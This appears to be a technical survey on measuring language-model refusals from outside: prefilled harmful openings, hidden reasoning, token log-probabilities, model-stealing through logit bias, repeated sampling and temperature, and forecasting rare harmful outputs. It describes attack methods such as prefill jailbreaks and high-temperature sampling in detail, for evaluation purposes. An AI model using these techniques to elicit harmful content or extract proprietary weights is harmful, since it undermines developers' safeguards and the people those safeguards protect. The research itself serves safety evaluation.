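DeepSeek's prefix feature provides the clearest test because DeepSeek designed it to continue a supplied beginning. The text-completion result is harder to interpret because that interface takes plain text instead of a list of messages, and 41% of its AdvBench responses were harmful even without the added passage. The result reflects how the model behaves outside its usual chat format more than how well it recovers from a harmful beginning.

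For the Gemini, Grok, Claude and GPT models, Li and colleagues used one ordinary chat interface and put the passage in a final assistant message. They do not establish which services continued the message and which started a new turn. The Gemini results are still informative, because adding the message raised the share of harmful responses from below 2% to between 67% and 84%, however Google's software handled it. The low results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini may mean that the models resisted a real prefill or that they never received one. Grok's low figures partly reflect a separate safeguard, which returned error messages before any continuation could be judged.

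Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well be more robust than Sonnet 4, whose refusals almost disappeared in the other study, but its 3.46% could also reflect differences between the tests. Zhang and colleagues supplied up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer, whereas Li and colleagues supplied a few sentences that announced an intention to help. The two studies also used different interfaces and judges. To show that the newer model is more robust, researchers would need to test both models with the same prefills through an API known to continue them.

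### Does a refusal after a prefill show deep alignment?

A model might refuse after a prefill because it recognises that someone else wrote the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster games, so that ordinary safety refusals would not confuse the result. They kept only questions on which a model stated the same preference across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and measured whether the model returned to its usual preference and whether it said, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own.

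Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these opposing prefills, depending on where the researchers inserted them, and never flagged its own text as a prefill. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of the passages inserted as reasoning. When the prefill was the beginning of the answer, Claude flagged it but followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without flagging it in 12%.

The two behaviours also responded to different cues. Rewriting an inserted passage in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. This offers users of refusal curves some reassurance, because it suggests that an unfamiliar style is not the main reason a model abandons a prefilled answer. However, the evidence comes from questions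 about games and drinks, and models may recognise a harmful passage as foreign more easily. In a separate test with transcripts of seriously harmful conduct, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the inserted messages, but Wang and colleagues could not measure false alarms because they had no comparable transcripts by Claude itself.

How much recognition matters depends on the purpose of the test. A model that refuses because it recognises that it didn't write the prefilled text is still protected against users who misuse a prefill feature, since it didn't write an attacker's text either. But if the test is meant to show whether the model would recover after starting a harmful answer by itself, recognition could make it look safer than it is.

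The author of the prefill may matter even when the model does not comment on it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident. Five open-weight chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the other models. Every model was most confident when reading its own text. The difference was almost absent in models with about two billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion, so experiments on small models may understate it. The base version of the Llama model was not more confident when reading its own text.

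G. and Lindsey show that a foreign prefill puts a large model in a different state from the one it is in when it continues its own words. They did not measure refusals, so their results do not show whether a foreign prefill makes a refusal more or less likely. All the prefills behind Claude Sonnet 4's curve came from a GPT model. Running the same test with prefills from two or three sources would show how much the curve depends on the source.

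### When the model reasons first

When a model reasons before it answers, the first visible token is no longer the first one it generates. If the service hides the reasoning, what an outsider observes is an average over all the reasoning that the model might have produced:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, z)$$

Here x is the request and z is one possible passage of hidden reasoning. The first factor is the probability that the model produces that passage, and the second is the probability that it refuses after doing so.

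Very different models can have the same average refusal rate, and an outsider who sees only their answers cannot tell them apart. Suppose that 80% of one model's reasoning passages lead to a refusal 99% of the time, while the other 20% lead to one only 5% of the time. Overall, it refuses about 80% of requests. A second model might have an 80% chance of refusing after every passage. The first model's decision is practically settled once it has finished reasoning, while the second's is still open when the answer begins.

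On open-weight models, researchers can measure the second factor directly. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) generated eight reasoning passages for each request, cut them off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They computed the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight answers that refused. The value is zero if all eight agree and would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin toss. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 for all four models tested. A classifier that read the model's internal state at the first reasoning token could predict the outcome with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

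If closed models behave similarly, the tokens that settle a refusal come early in the hidden reasoning, where outsiders can neither read nor replace them. A prefill of the visible answer then tests something else, and what it tests depends on the API. If the API skips the reasoning, the result describes the model in a mode that customers may not use. If the model reasons first and the API then inserts the harmful beginning h, the evaluator measures

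$$\sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, z, h)$$

In that case, the model's reasoning may end with a decision to refuse, while the prefilled answer begins by complying. A refusal could then come from the training that shaped the answer or from the reasoning before it, and the curve cannot separate the two.

With downloaded weights, evaluators can put a prefill inside the reasoning or skip the reasoning altogether, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) did in their study of 50 models, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. The choice can decide the result. When Li and colleagues used a more strongly worded passage on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, none of its AdvBench responses were harmful with full reasoning, but 35.2% were when they steered it straight to the answer. This may be compatible with the finding that outcomes settle early,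 because Ri and colleagues studied reasoning that the models had begun themselves, while Li and colleagues forced a harmful beginning on the model. Reasoning may help a model more with recovering from a forced beginning than with reconsidering its own decision.

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can also miss harmful material in its reasoning. Li and colleagues placed the stronger passage at the start of the reasoning in nine open-weight models and judged the reasoning and answers separately. On average, 16.6% of the answers were harmful, but 32.5% of the responses contained harmful material in the reasoning, the answer or both. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller because the classifier sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it.

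Evaluators cannot get around this by writing imitation reasoning into the visible answer. Wang and colleagues used this method on closed models that did not accept prefilled reasoning, but they acknowledge that visible text labelled as thinking is not equivalent to a model's hidden reasoning.

### Why asking for an opening is no substitute

The newest Claude models reject prefills, so an evaluator might instead ask the model, in the prompt, to begin its answer with certain words. This moves the words from the model's turn to the user's, where they are part of the request that the model has learned to assess. The model also still generates the first token of its answer itself.

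Li and colleagues tested how much position matters in 32 open-weight models by placing the same passages either at the end of the user's message or at the beginning of the answer. At the end of the message, the passages raised the average share of harmful responses by 2.8 percentage points with reasoning and 5.0 without it. At the beginning of the answer, they raised it by 34.6 and 41.4 points. This comparison isolates the effect of moving the same words from the message to the answer. It doesn't directly test asking a model to begin its answer in a certain way, because the passages were not instructions to do so.

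Asking also mixes two probabilities that a prefill keeps apart. If x′ is the request with the added instruction and h is the harmful opening, then

$$P(\text{harmful answer starting with } h \mid x') = P(h \mid x')\,P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid x', h)$$

A prefill supplies h, so the evaluator measures the second factor alone, for the original request. An instruction to start with h requires the model to produce h first. If it does so 1% of the time but then always continues harmfully, only 1% of its answers will start with h and be harmful. The model would look almost perfectly safe even though it never recovers once a harmful answer has begun. Counting only the answers that start with h doesn't solve this, because it selects the requests on which the model has already complied.

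## What do token probabilities reveal?

If one model refuses a request 98% of the time and another refuses it 80% of the time, an evaluator who asks each model once will usually see two refusals. The evaluator can still detect the difference from one request to each model by comparing the probabilities of the first token.

### From logits to a short list

At every step, the last layer of a language model computes a number for each token in the vocabulary. This number, the token's logit, can be positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

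$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. Log-probabilities normally describe the case T = 1, where

$$\log P(i) = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the same for every token, so two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and values of −0.02, −2.3 and −6.9 correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 10% and 0.1%.

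Where OpenAI offers log-probabilities, its API returns one for each token of the visible answer and lists the most likely tokens at that position. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) limited this list to five tokens, and the limit later rose to 20. If the sampled token is not among the 20 most likely, the API returns the placeholder −9999.0 instead of its log-probability. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a list of 20 covers about one token in 5,000.

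The few tokens an API lists can still account for nearly all the probability. In *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the lists of token probabilities for a poem a model wrote. The model sampled "B" as its first token, with a probability of 24%, although "In" had 65%. The 20 listed tokens together accounted for 99.9%. Later in the poem, where many words would have fitted, the listed tokens accounted for only 94.5%, and the model sampled a word that wasn't listed.

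*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Of the 710 reachable endpoints, 164 returned log-probabilities, with five to 20 values per token. Many of those 164 endpoints served open-weight models. Among the closed models tried in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned usable lists of log-probabilities, and most of the leading closed models now return none.

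### Adding up the refusals

To estimate how likely a model is to refuse, an evaluator can choose a set R of tokens that usually open a refusal and add up their probabilities:

$$P_{refuse}(x) = \sum_{t \in R} P(t \mid x)$$

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of tokens that typically begin a refusal and converts the sum, P, to log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Log-odds are zero when P is 50%, and they spread out values near 0% and 100%, where well-trained models' probabilities tend to fall. For one small Gemma model, a single token was enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

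The following invented lists show the first token of two models' answers to the same harmful request:

| First token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| "Sorry" | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| "Here" | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| All others | 0.01 | 0.08 |

If answers that begin with "I" or "Sorry" are refusals, and those two first tokens have a combined probability of 0.98 in model A and 0.80 in model B, then the log-odds of refusal are 3.9 and 1.4. An evaluator who samples one answer from each model has a 78% chance of seeing two refusals and therefore no difference between the models. The token probabilities show that model B is ten times as likely as model A to start with something else.

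Researchers with access to model weights have found margins between refusal and compliance that sampled text would almost never reveal. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) measured the gap between the highest refusal logit and the highest affirmative logit in three small open-weight models and their base versions. Safety training widened the gap on at least 97.5% of 520 harmful requests. In the Llama model, the median gap rose from 0.8 to 12.7. A logit gap is the logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so at the median the top refusal token went from about twice as likely as the top affirmative token to more than 300,000 times as likely.

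The sum is also useful when refusals are rare. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) points out that the probability of a refusal token can be low for every request and still differ greatly between harmful and harmless ones. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 1% of the time on harmful requests and 0.01% of the time on harmless ones. It clearly distinguishes the two, but nearly all its sampled answers would comply. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) also scores log-probabilities when looking for faint traces of particular training data, because counting outputs would take many samples per query to be as precise.

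Estimating refusal from token probabilities depends on choosing the right tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked its choice against labelled answers and found that "I" opened most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. For Qwen3-8B, the set of refusal tokens also had to include "As", from "As a language model". Compliant answers begin in more varied ways. In *SDialog* (2025), the most likely opening for harmless requests, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26.

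A single token can still mislead, because "I" begins both "I can't" and "I can". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) therefore used the probability of the whole phrase "I can't" in a small Llama model. It summed the probabilities of two versions of the phrase, because the apostrophe has two Unicode forms that the model treats as different tokens. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, but its probability separated refusals from other answers with an AUROC of only 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a larger set of phrases. This method needs to account for overlaps, because it would otherwise count an answer twice when one phrase is the beginning of another.

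Whole phrases are harder to score through an API. The probabilities listed for the second token depend on the first token the model drew, so an evaluator who receives an answer starting with "Sorry" can't see what would have followed "I". Safe completions need no stock opening, so the evaluator would also have to read a sample of each model's answers first to learn which openings go with refusals.

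A truncated list leaves some uncertainty, but its size is known. If the listed refusal tokens have a total probability r and the whole list has a total probability s, then

$$r \le P_{refuse}(x) \le r + (1 - s)$$

If the listed refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.80 and all listed tokens together have 0.95, the true probability of a refusal token lies between 0.80 and 0.85, since unlisted tokens share the remaining 0.05. Chauvin and colleagues note that an unlisted token can't be more likely than the least likely listed one, so the range is often narrower. If three refusal tokens are missing from the list and the lowest listed probability is 0.003, they can add at most 0.009 to the 0.80.

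*Auditing the Judge* (2026) tested on three open-weight models whether truncating the list of token probabilities matters in practice. The models answered yes or no, and in the worst case a list of 20 tokens omitted both words for seven of 4,883 records. This is an easy case because the instructions allow only two answers. Refusals can begin in more ways, so evaluators should report the range of values consistent with the missing probability instead of assuming that it is negligible.

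### A lower bound on KL divergence

A list of 20 tokens is too short to calculate a KL divergence, but two such lists can give a lower bound on it.

Suppose an evaluator sorts the vocabulary into groups, and let P(G) be the total probability that distribution P gives to group G. The divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_G P(G)\log\frac{P(G)}{Q(G)} + \sum_G P(G)\,D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid G) \parallel Q(\cdot \mid G)\big)$$

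The first sum compares the groups as wholes, and the second adds the differences between the two distributions within each group. A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving out the second sum can't raise the total. Grouping tokens therefore never makes two distributions look more different than they are.

The simplest grouping has two groups, refusal tokens and everything else. If P gives the refusal tokens a total of p and Q gives them q, then

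$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) \ge p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Take two snapshots of a model, one with a refusal probability of 0.98 and the other with 0.10:

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.10} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.90} \approx 2.237 - 0.076 \approx 2.16$$

The full divergence is at least 2.16 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The two refusal sums also show the direction of the change, which the divergence alone does not.

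If truncation leaves p and q uncertain, the evaluator has to use the possible values that are closest together. For example, if the evaluator can only tell from the second list that q is between 0.10 and 0.13, they use 0.13, which gives a guaranteed bound of 1.90 nats.

Finer groups can raise the bound. Suppose the first snapshot's 0.98 consists of 0.90 for "I" and 0.08 for "Sorry", while the second snapshot's 0.10 consists of 0.02 for "I" and 0.08 for "Sorry". Treating the two words as separate groups raises the bound from 2.16 to 3.35 nats, because the entire drop came from "I". An evaluator can give each token that appears in both lists its own group and put all other tokens into a single group.

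No list of token probabilities can give an upper bound on the divergence if it leaves tokens out. Q may give almost no probability to an unlisted token that P still gives some probability, and the smaller Q's value is, the more that token adds to the divergence. A lower bound near zero is therefore not evidence that two distributions are alike. For example, two snapshots could both refuse 98% of the time, one starting its refusals with "I" and the other with "Sorry", and the two-group bound would be exactly zero even though the distributions differ.

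### Why the bound is not the weights-based measure

Researchers with the weights can compare a safety-trained model with its base version. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) does this by subtracting one model's probability from the other's for every token in their shared vocabulary. Outsiders can usually compare only two snapshots of a closed model, or one snapshot under two settings, such as different instructions. These comparisons show how much an update or an instruction changed the model's probabilities, but not how much safety training did. The 2.16 nats in the example therefore cannot be compared with a divergence from a base model, the kind of change Bach and colleagues studied.

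Comparing snapshots of token probabilities can show that an endpoint has changed, and it takes very little data. Chauvin and colleagues averaged the first-token log-probabilities from repeated one-letter prompts and tested whether two sets of averages differed by more than chance. On open-weight models they had deliberately altered, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The test can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in hardware, or show whether refusals became firmer. To measure refusals, an evaluator would have to send harmful requests and compare the total probability of first tokens that begin a refusal.

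Token probabilities are hard to compare between models from different developers because the models may use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep a word whole where another splits it, so the two models have no common list of tokens over which to calculate a divergence. Comparing the probabilities of whole phrases partly solves this, since both models assign some probability to an answer that begins with "I cannot", however many tokens the phrase takes.

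*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that summed phrase probabilities favour short phrases. It instead takes the best-scoring phrase and divides its log-probability by the number of tokens, which the paper presents as fair across languages and tokenizers. But the division can make scores depend on how a tokenizer splits the phrase. If two models both give a phrase a probability of 0.5, and one tokenizer splits it into two tokens and the other into four, their scores are −0.35 and −0.17. It is safer to compare undivided probabilities when the phrase and language are the same.

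The weights-based measure compares both models along one fixed harmful answer, whereas an API returns probabilities only along the text that the model itself generates. This makes no difference at the first token, because only the request precedes it. After that, two snapshots may generate different words, and their probabilities then depend on different preceding text. A prefill would keep them on the same text, but few closed models offer both prefill and log-probabilities. Until 2023, OpenAI's API also returned log-probabilities for text in the prompt, which would have let an evaluator score an entire prepared answer.

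### Harmful continuations beneath a refusal

Log-probabilities can also show which tokens rank just below the one the model samples. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, examined models trained to refuse after a harmful prefill, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* had proposed. These models refused when given an ordinary prefill. At each step, however, harmful continuations remained among the 20 most likely tokens, below the refusal, and the researchers showed that the models could still generate harmful content from those tokens.

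The paper attributes this to training that matches the probabilities of the desired answers but not the ranking of the tokens. Its remedy limits the model's attention to the harmful prefill during generation. In tests on three popular open-weight models, this improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a measure of how harmful answers are, by a factor of up to 4.7, though typical gains may have been smaller.

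Anyone testing only the sampled text would have concluded that these models were deeply aligned, because the refusal tokens held most of the probability at every length and the refusal curve would have been nearly flat. This is a reason to record the lists of token probabilities alongside the answers when an API provides them, particularly when comparing a model before and after such training.

A token's rank alone is weak evidence of danger, though. In the forum user's poem, the twentieth token had a probability of 0.01% at the first position and 0.3% at a later one, so the same rank can correspond to very different probabilities. A token such as "The" could also begin a refusal, a safe explanation or a harmful answer. A researcher with the weights can follow each continuation to see where it leads, but a customer of a closed model generally sees only the list of top tokens and their probabilities.

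### What returned probabilities leaked in 2024

Two research groups showed in March 2024 that token probabilities also reveal how a model is built. The last layer multiplies the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix to produce a much longer list of logits. The logits can therefore vary in only h independent directions, whatever the requests. Anyone with enough complete outputs can count those directions and learn h, an indication of the model's size.

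Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, reconstructed complete outputs from OpenAI's partial lists of token probabilities using logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the probability of chosen tokens. They found that the hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for the old model ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered the whole last layer of both models, up to a mathematical transformation, for less than $20. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the sizes. The team also found h for GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated it at about 4,096. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but chose the lower figure because developers usually pick powers of two and errors in the data would inflate the count.

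OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The changes also affected evaluation, because calculating an exact KL divergence requires complete outputs. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should treat this access as a feature, since customers could use it to detect unannounced updates and identify which model an API is serving. Carlini and colleagues treated it mainly as a security problem. They discussed several defences, including adding random noise to the logits, which they acknowledged could make models less useful. The noise would also make refusal sums less precise. Both papers give developers a commercial reason to limit access to log-probabilities.

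### Checking the numbers

An API may process probabilities before it returns them. The clearest sign is the log-probability of −9999.0 that users in the forum thread reported receiving from OpenAI, starting in March 2025, for ordinary tokens such as brackets and colons. A model would never in practice draw a token whose true log-probability was −9999, so the value cannot be the real one. Evaluators should treat it as missing data, because a single such value would dominate any average.

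In the thread's lists, the gaps between the values at each position are also multiples of one eighth, apart from tiny rounding differences. Software that stores logits at low precision could produce this pattern, though one user took it as a sign that OpenAI was tampering with the numbers. Either way, one step of an eighth changes a probability by about 13%, so finer differences between tokens in a single list mean little. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, claims without evidence that OpenAI calculates a separate, "fake" softmax for the API.

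Outsiders can check the consistency of what they receive in several ways:

- **Add up the list.** The probabilities should not exceed one by more than rounding error. If they come to exactly one even where many words would fit, the API has probably rescaled them to the listed tokens. The poem's totals of 99.9% and 94.5% suggest that OpenAI had not done so there.
- **Change the temperature**, where the API allows it. If the values come from before the temperature setting, the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities stays the same. If they come from after it, the gap is divided by T. According to *How to get probs directly*, a thread on the forum of the serving software vLLM, version 1 of that software returns the earlier values.
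- **Repeat the request.** Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks, and the values fluctuated around stable averages. Other customers' requests and differences in hardware can cause this, so variation is not a sign of tampering, but a single reading is less exact than its decimals suggest.
- **Compare the probabilities with what the model draws.** If the API reports 0.90 for "I" at the settings in use, about nine in ten answers should begin with it.

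*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows why a downloaded copy is an imperfect standard even for open-weight models. It tested two such models, set to always choose the most likely token, and found that across 100 queries the outputs from commercial services never fully matched those from the researchers' own computers. A closed model has no downloadable copy to compare with, so its own answers are the main check. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) recommends counting answers instead whenever an API rescales its list of token probabilities or reports probabilities that do not match how often each answer appears.

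## What does repeated sampling reveal?

Most leading closed models no longer return token probabilities, but an outsider can still send the same request many times and count the harmful answers. This requires no special setting and covers the whole answer instead of just its opening. However, rare answers take very many tries to find.

### From a count to a bound

If a model gives a harmful answer to a request with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in n tries is

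$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails on a request 0.1% of the time, an evaluator who sends that request 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

If a model gives no harmful answers in n tries, that limits how large p, the probability of a harmful answer on each try, can plausibly be, though it doesn't show that p is zero. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, so 300 tries without a harmful answer give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tries, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000.

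The margin-of-error formula for refusal curves fails here because it gives a margin of zero when the count is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this. Its lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least the observed count, and its upper end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that count. For ten harmful answers in 10,000 tries, the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%, so even with 10,000 tries the upper end is nearly four times the lower end.

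Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open-weight models. They used plain requests without any attack. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer:

| Model | One answer, most likely token at each step | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
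|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the models' ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, but to more requests beyond that.

Only the cost and the developer's reaction could stop an outsider from running this test on a closed model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at $10 per million output tokens. At that price and 500 tokens per answer, the test would cost about $16,000, not counting input or hidden reasoning.

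The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then even for a model that never gave a harmful answer, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The judge must have done better than that on Olmo's answers, but false alarms may be more common with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, the judges performed only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. It recommends collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the request as a failure.

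Judges also miss harmful answers, which weakens the zero-failures rule. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. If a judge misses a share m of harmful answers, the evaluator must divide the bound by 1 − m. With a miss rate of 34%, the 1% bound becomes 1.5%.

### How temperature changes the rate

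Because software divides the logits by the temperature T, the odds between two outcomes change by a simple rule:

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model can give only two answers, a refusal and a harmful one, and the harmful one has a probability of 0.001 at T = 1:

| Temperature | Probability of the harmful answer | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
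| 0.5 | about 0.000001 | about 3 million |
| 1 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 2 | about 0.031 | about 97 |

An evaluator who can set the temperature to 2 needs about a thirtieth as many tries to find this weak spot, and can then square the measured odds to get the odds at temperature 1. If a model accepts only the default temperature, the evaluator needs all 3,000 tries.

Low-temperature tests can make a model look safer than it is. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely option. Suppose a model has two possible answers to every request and assigns the harmful one a 40% probability. It would get a perfect safety score at T = 0 but give the harmful answer to about two in five requests at T = 1.

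Real answers do not follow the rule exactly, because software applies the temperature to each token, not to the whole answer. Suppose that at T = 1, one refusal opening has a probability of 40% and six compliant openings have 10% each. The model then complies 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, it complies 27% of the time, because squaring shrinks the six small probabilities more than the large one. At T = 0, it never complies. At high temperatures, the model draws more unlikely tokens throughout a long answer, which can make the answer too incoherent to be harmful. Squaring the odds measured at T = 2 therefore gives an unreliable estimate of the rate at T = 1.

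In most experiments, harm rises with temperature, but the size of the increase varies widely. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tested temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that attacks succeeded more often at higher temperatures on most models, with large differences between models. In *SafeChain* (2025), the safety score of the reasoning model R1-7B fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p made little difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports a marked jump in harmful answers at temperatures above 0.8 on one set of attacks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and found that harmfulness rose for models based on Llama, but found no discernible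 effect for those based on Mistral.

### How much results vary between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is a number that starts the software's random draws, so changing it changes which tokens the software picks. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

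When only the seed varied, 5% to 12% of requests changed label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1. The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, and Larsen attributes the variation there to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. The rate also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests changed label under one judge and 27% under another.

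These figures also count changes from refusal to partial compliance, so they do not mean that a quarter of requests sometimes get harmful answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where it's less clear what the model should do. Larsen's results also differ from the two-answer example, because full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that less coherent answers may explain this.

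A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. Overall scores are steadier than verdicts on single requests because the changes partly cancel out. If a tenth of 876 requests each had a 50% chance of refusal and the rest never changed, the overall refusal rate would usually stay within about one percentage point of its average. Random variation between runs therefore matters most when an evaluator has few requests or draws conclusions about particular ones. Differences between studies can be much larger because inconsistent protocols add both noise and bias, as *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues.

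### Forecasting rare answers from small samples

A developer who has tested a model on only a thousand requests may want to know how it will behave over a hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) starts from each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the paper forecasts the highest probability in a larger set.

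Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, such values tend towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the Gumbel distribution applies, which makes the line straight.

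If they are right, −log p for the riskiest request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the probability is about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

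Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method, so the remaining forecasts must often have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

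Most of these experiments used the log-probability of one specific harmful answer, which outsiders can rarely obtain. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each of 10,000 requests. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The error was smaller partly because 100 answers can't produce a measured rate between zero and 1%, which leaves less room for large misses.

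The forecasts rest on ten data points, so they change with the choice of test requests. They also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, and that assumption fails if attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, while a popular model answers billions of requests a day.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast a different quantity, the share S of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N attempts. A simple approach estimates each request's rate from n attempts and inserts it into the formula for at least one success. It then treats a request that failed 100 times as one that will always fail, although its true rate could be as high as 3%. Feng and colleagues instead fit a curve to the spread of rates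 across all requests, which leads to

$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The share rises faster when α is larger. If 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 70%.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on 159 requests, using several kinds of attack against an open-weight Llama model and OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 mini. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. The largest error, about six points, was an underestimate for GPT-4.1 mini. The method suits outsiders because it needs only counts.

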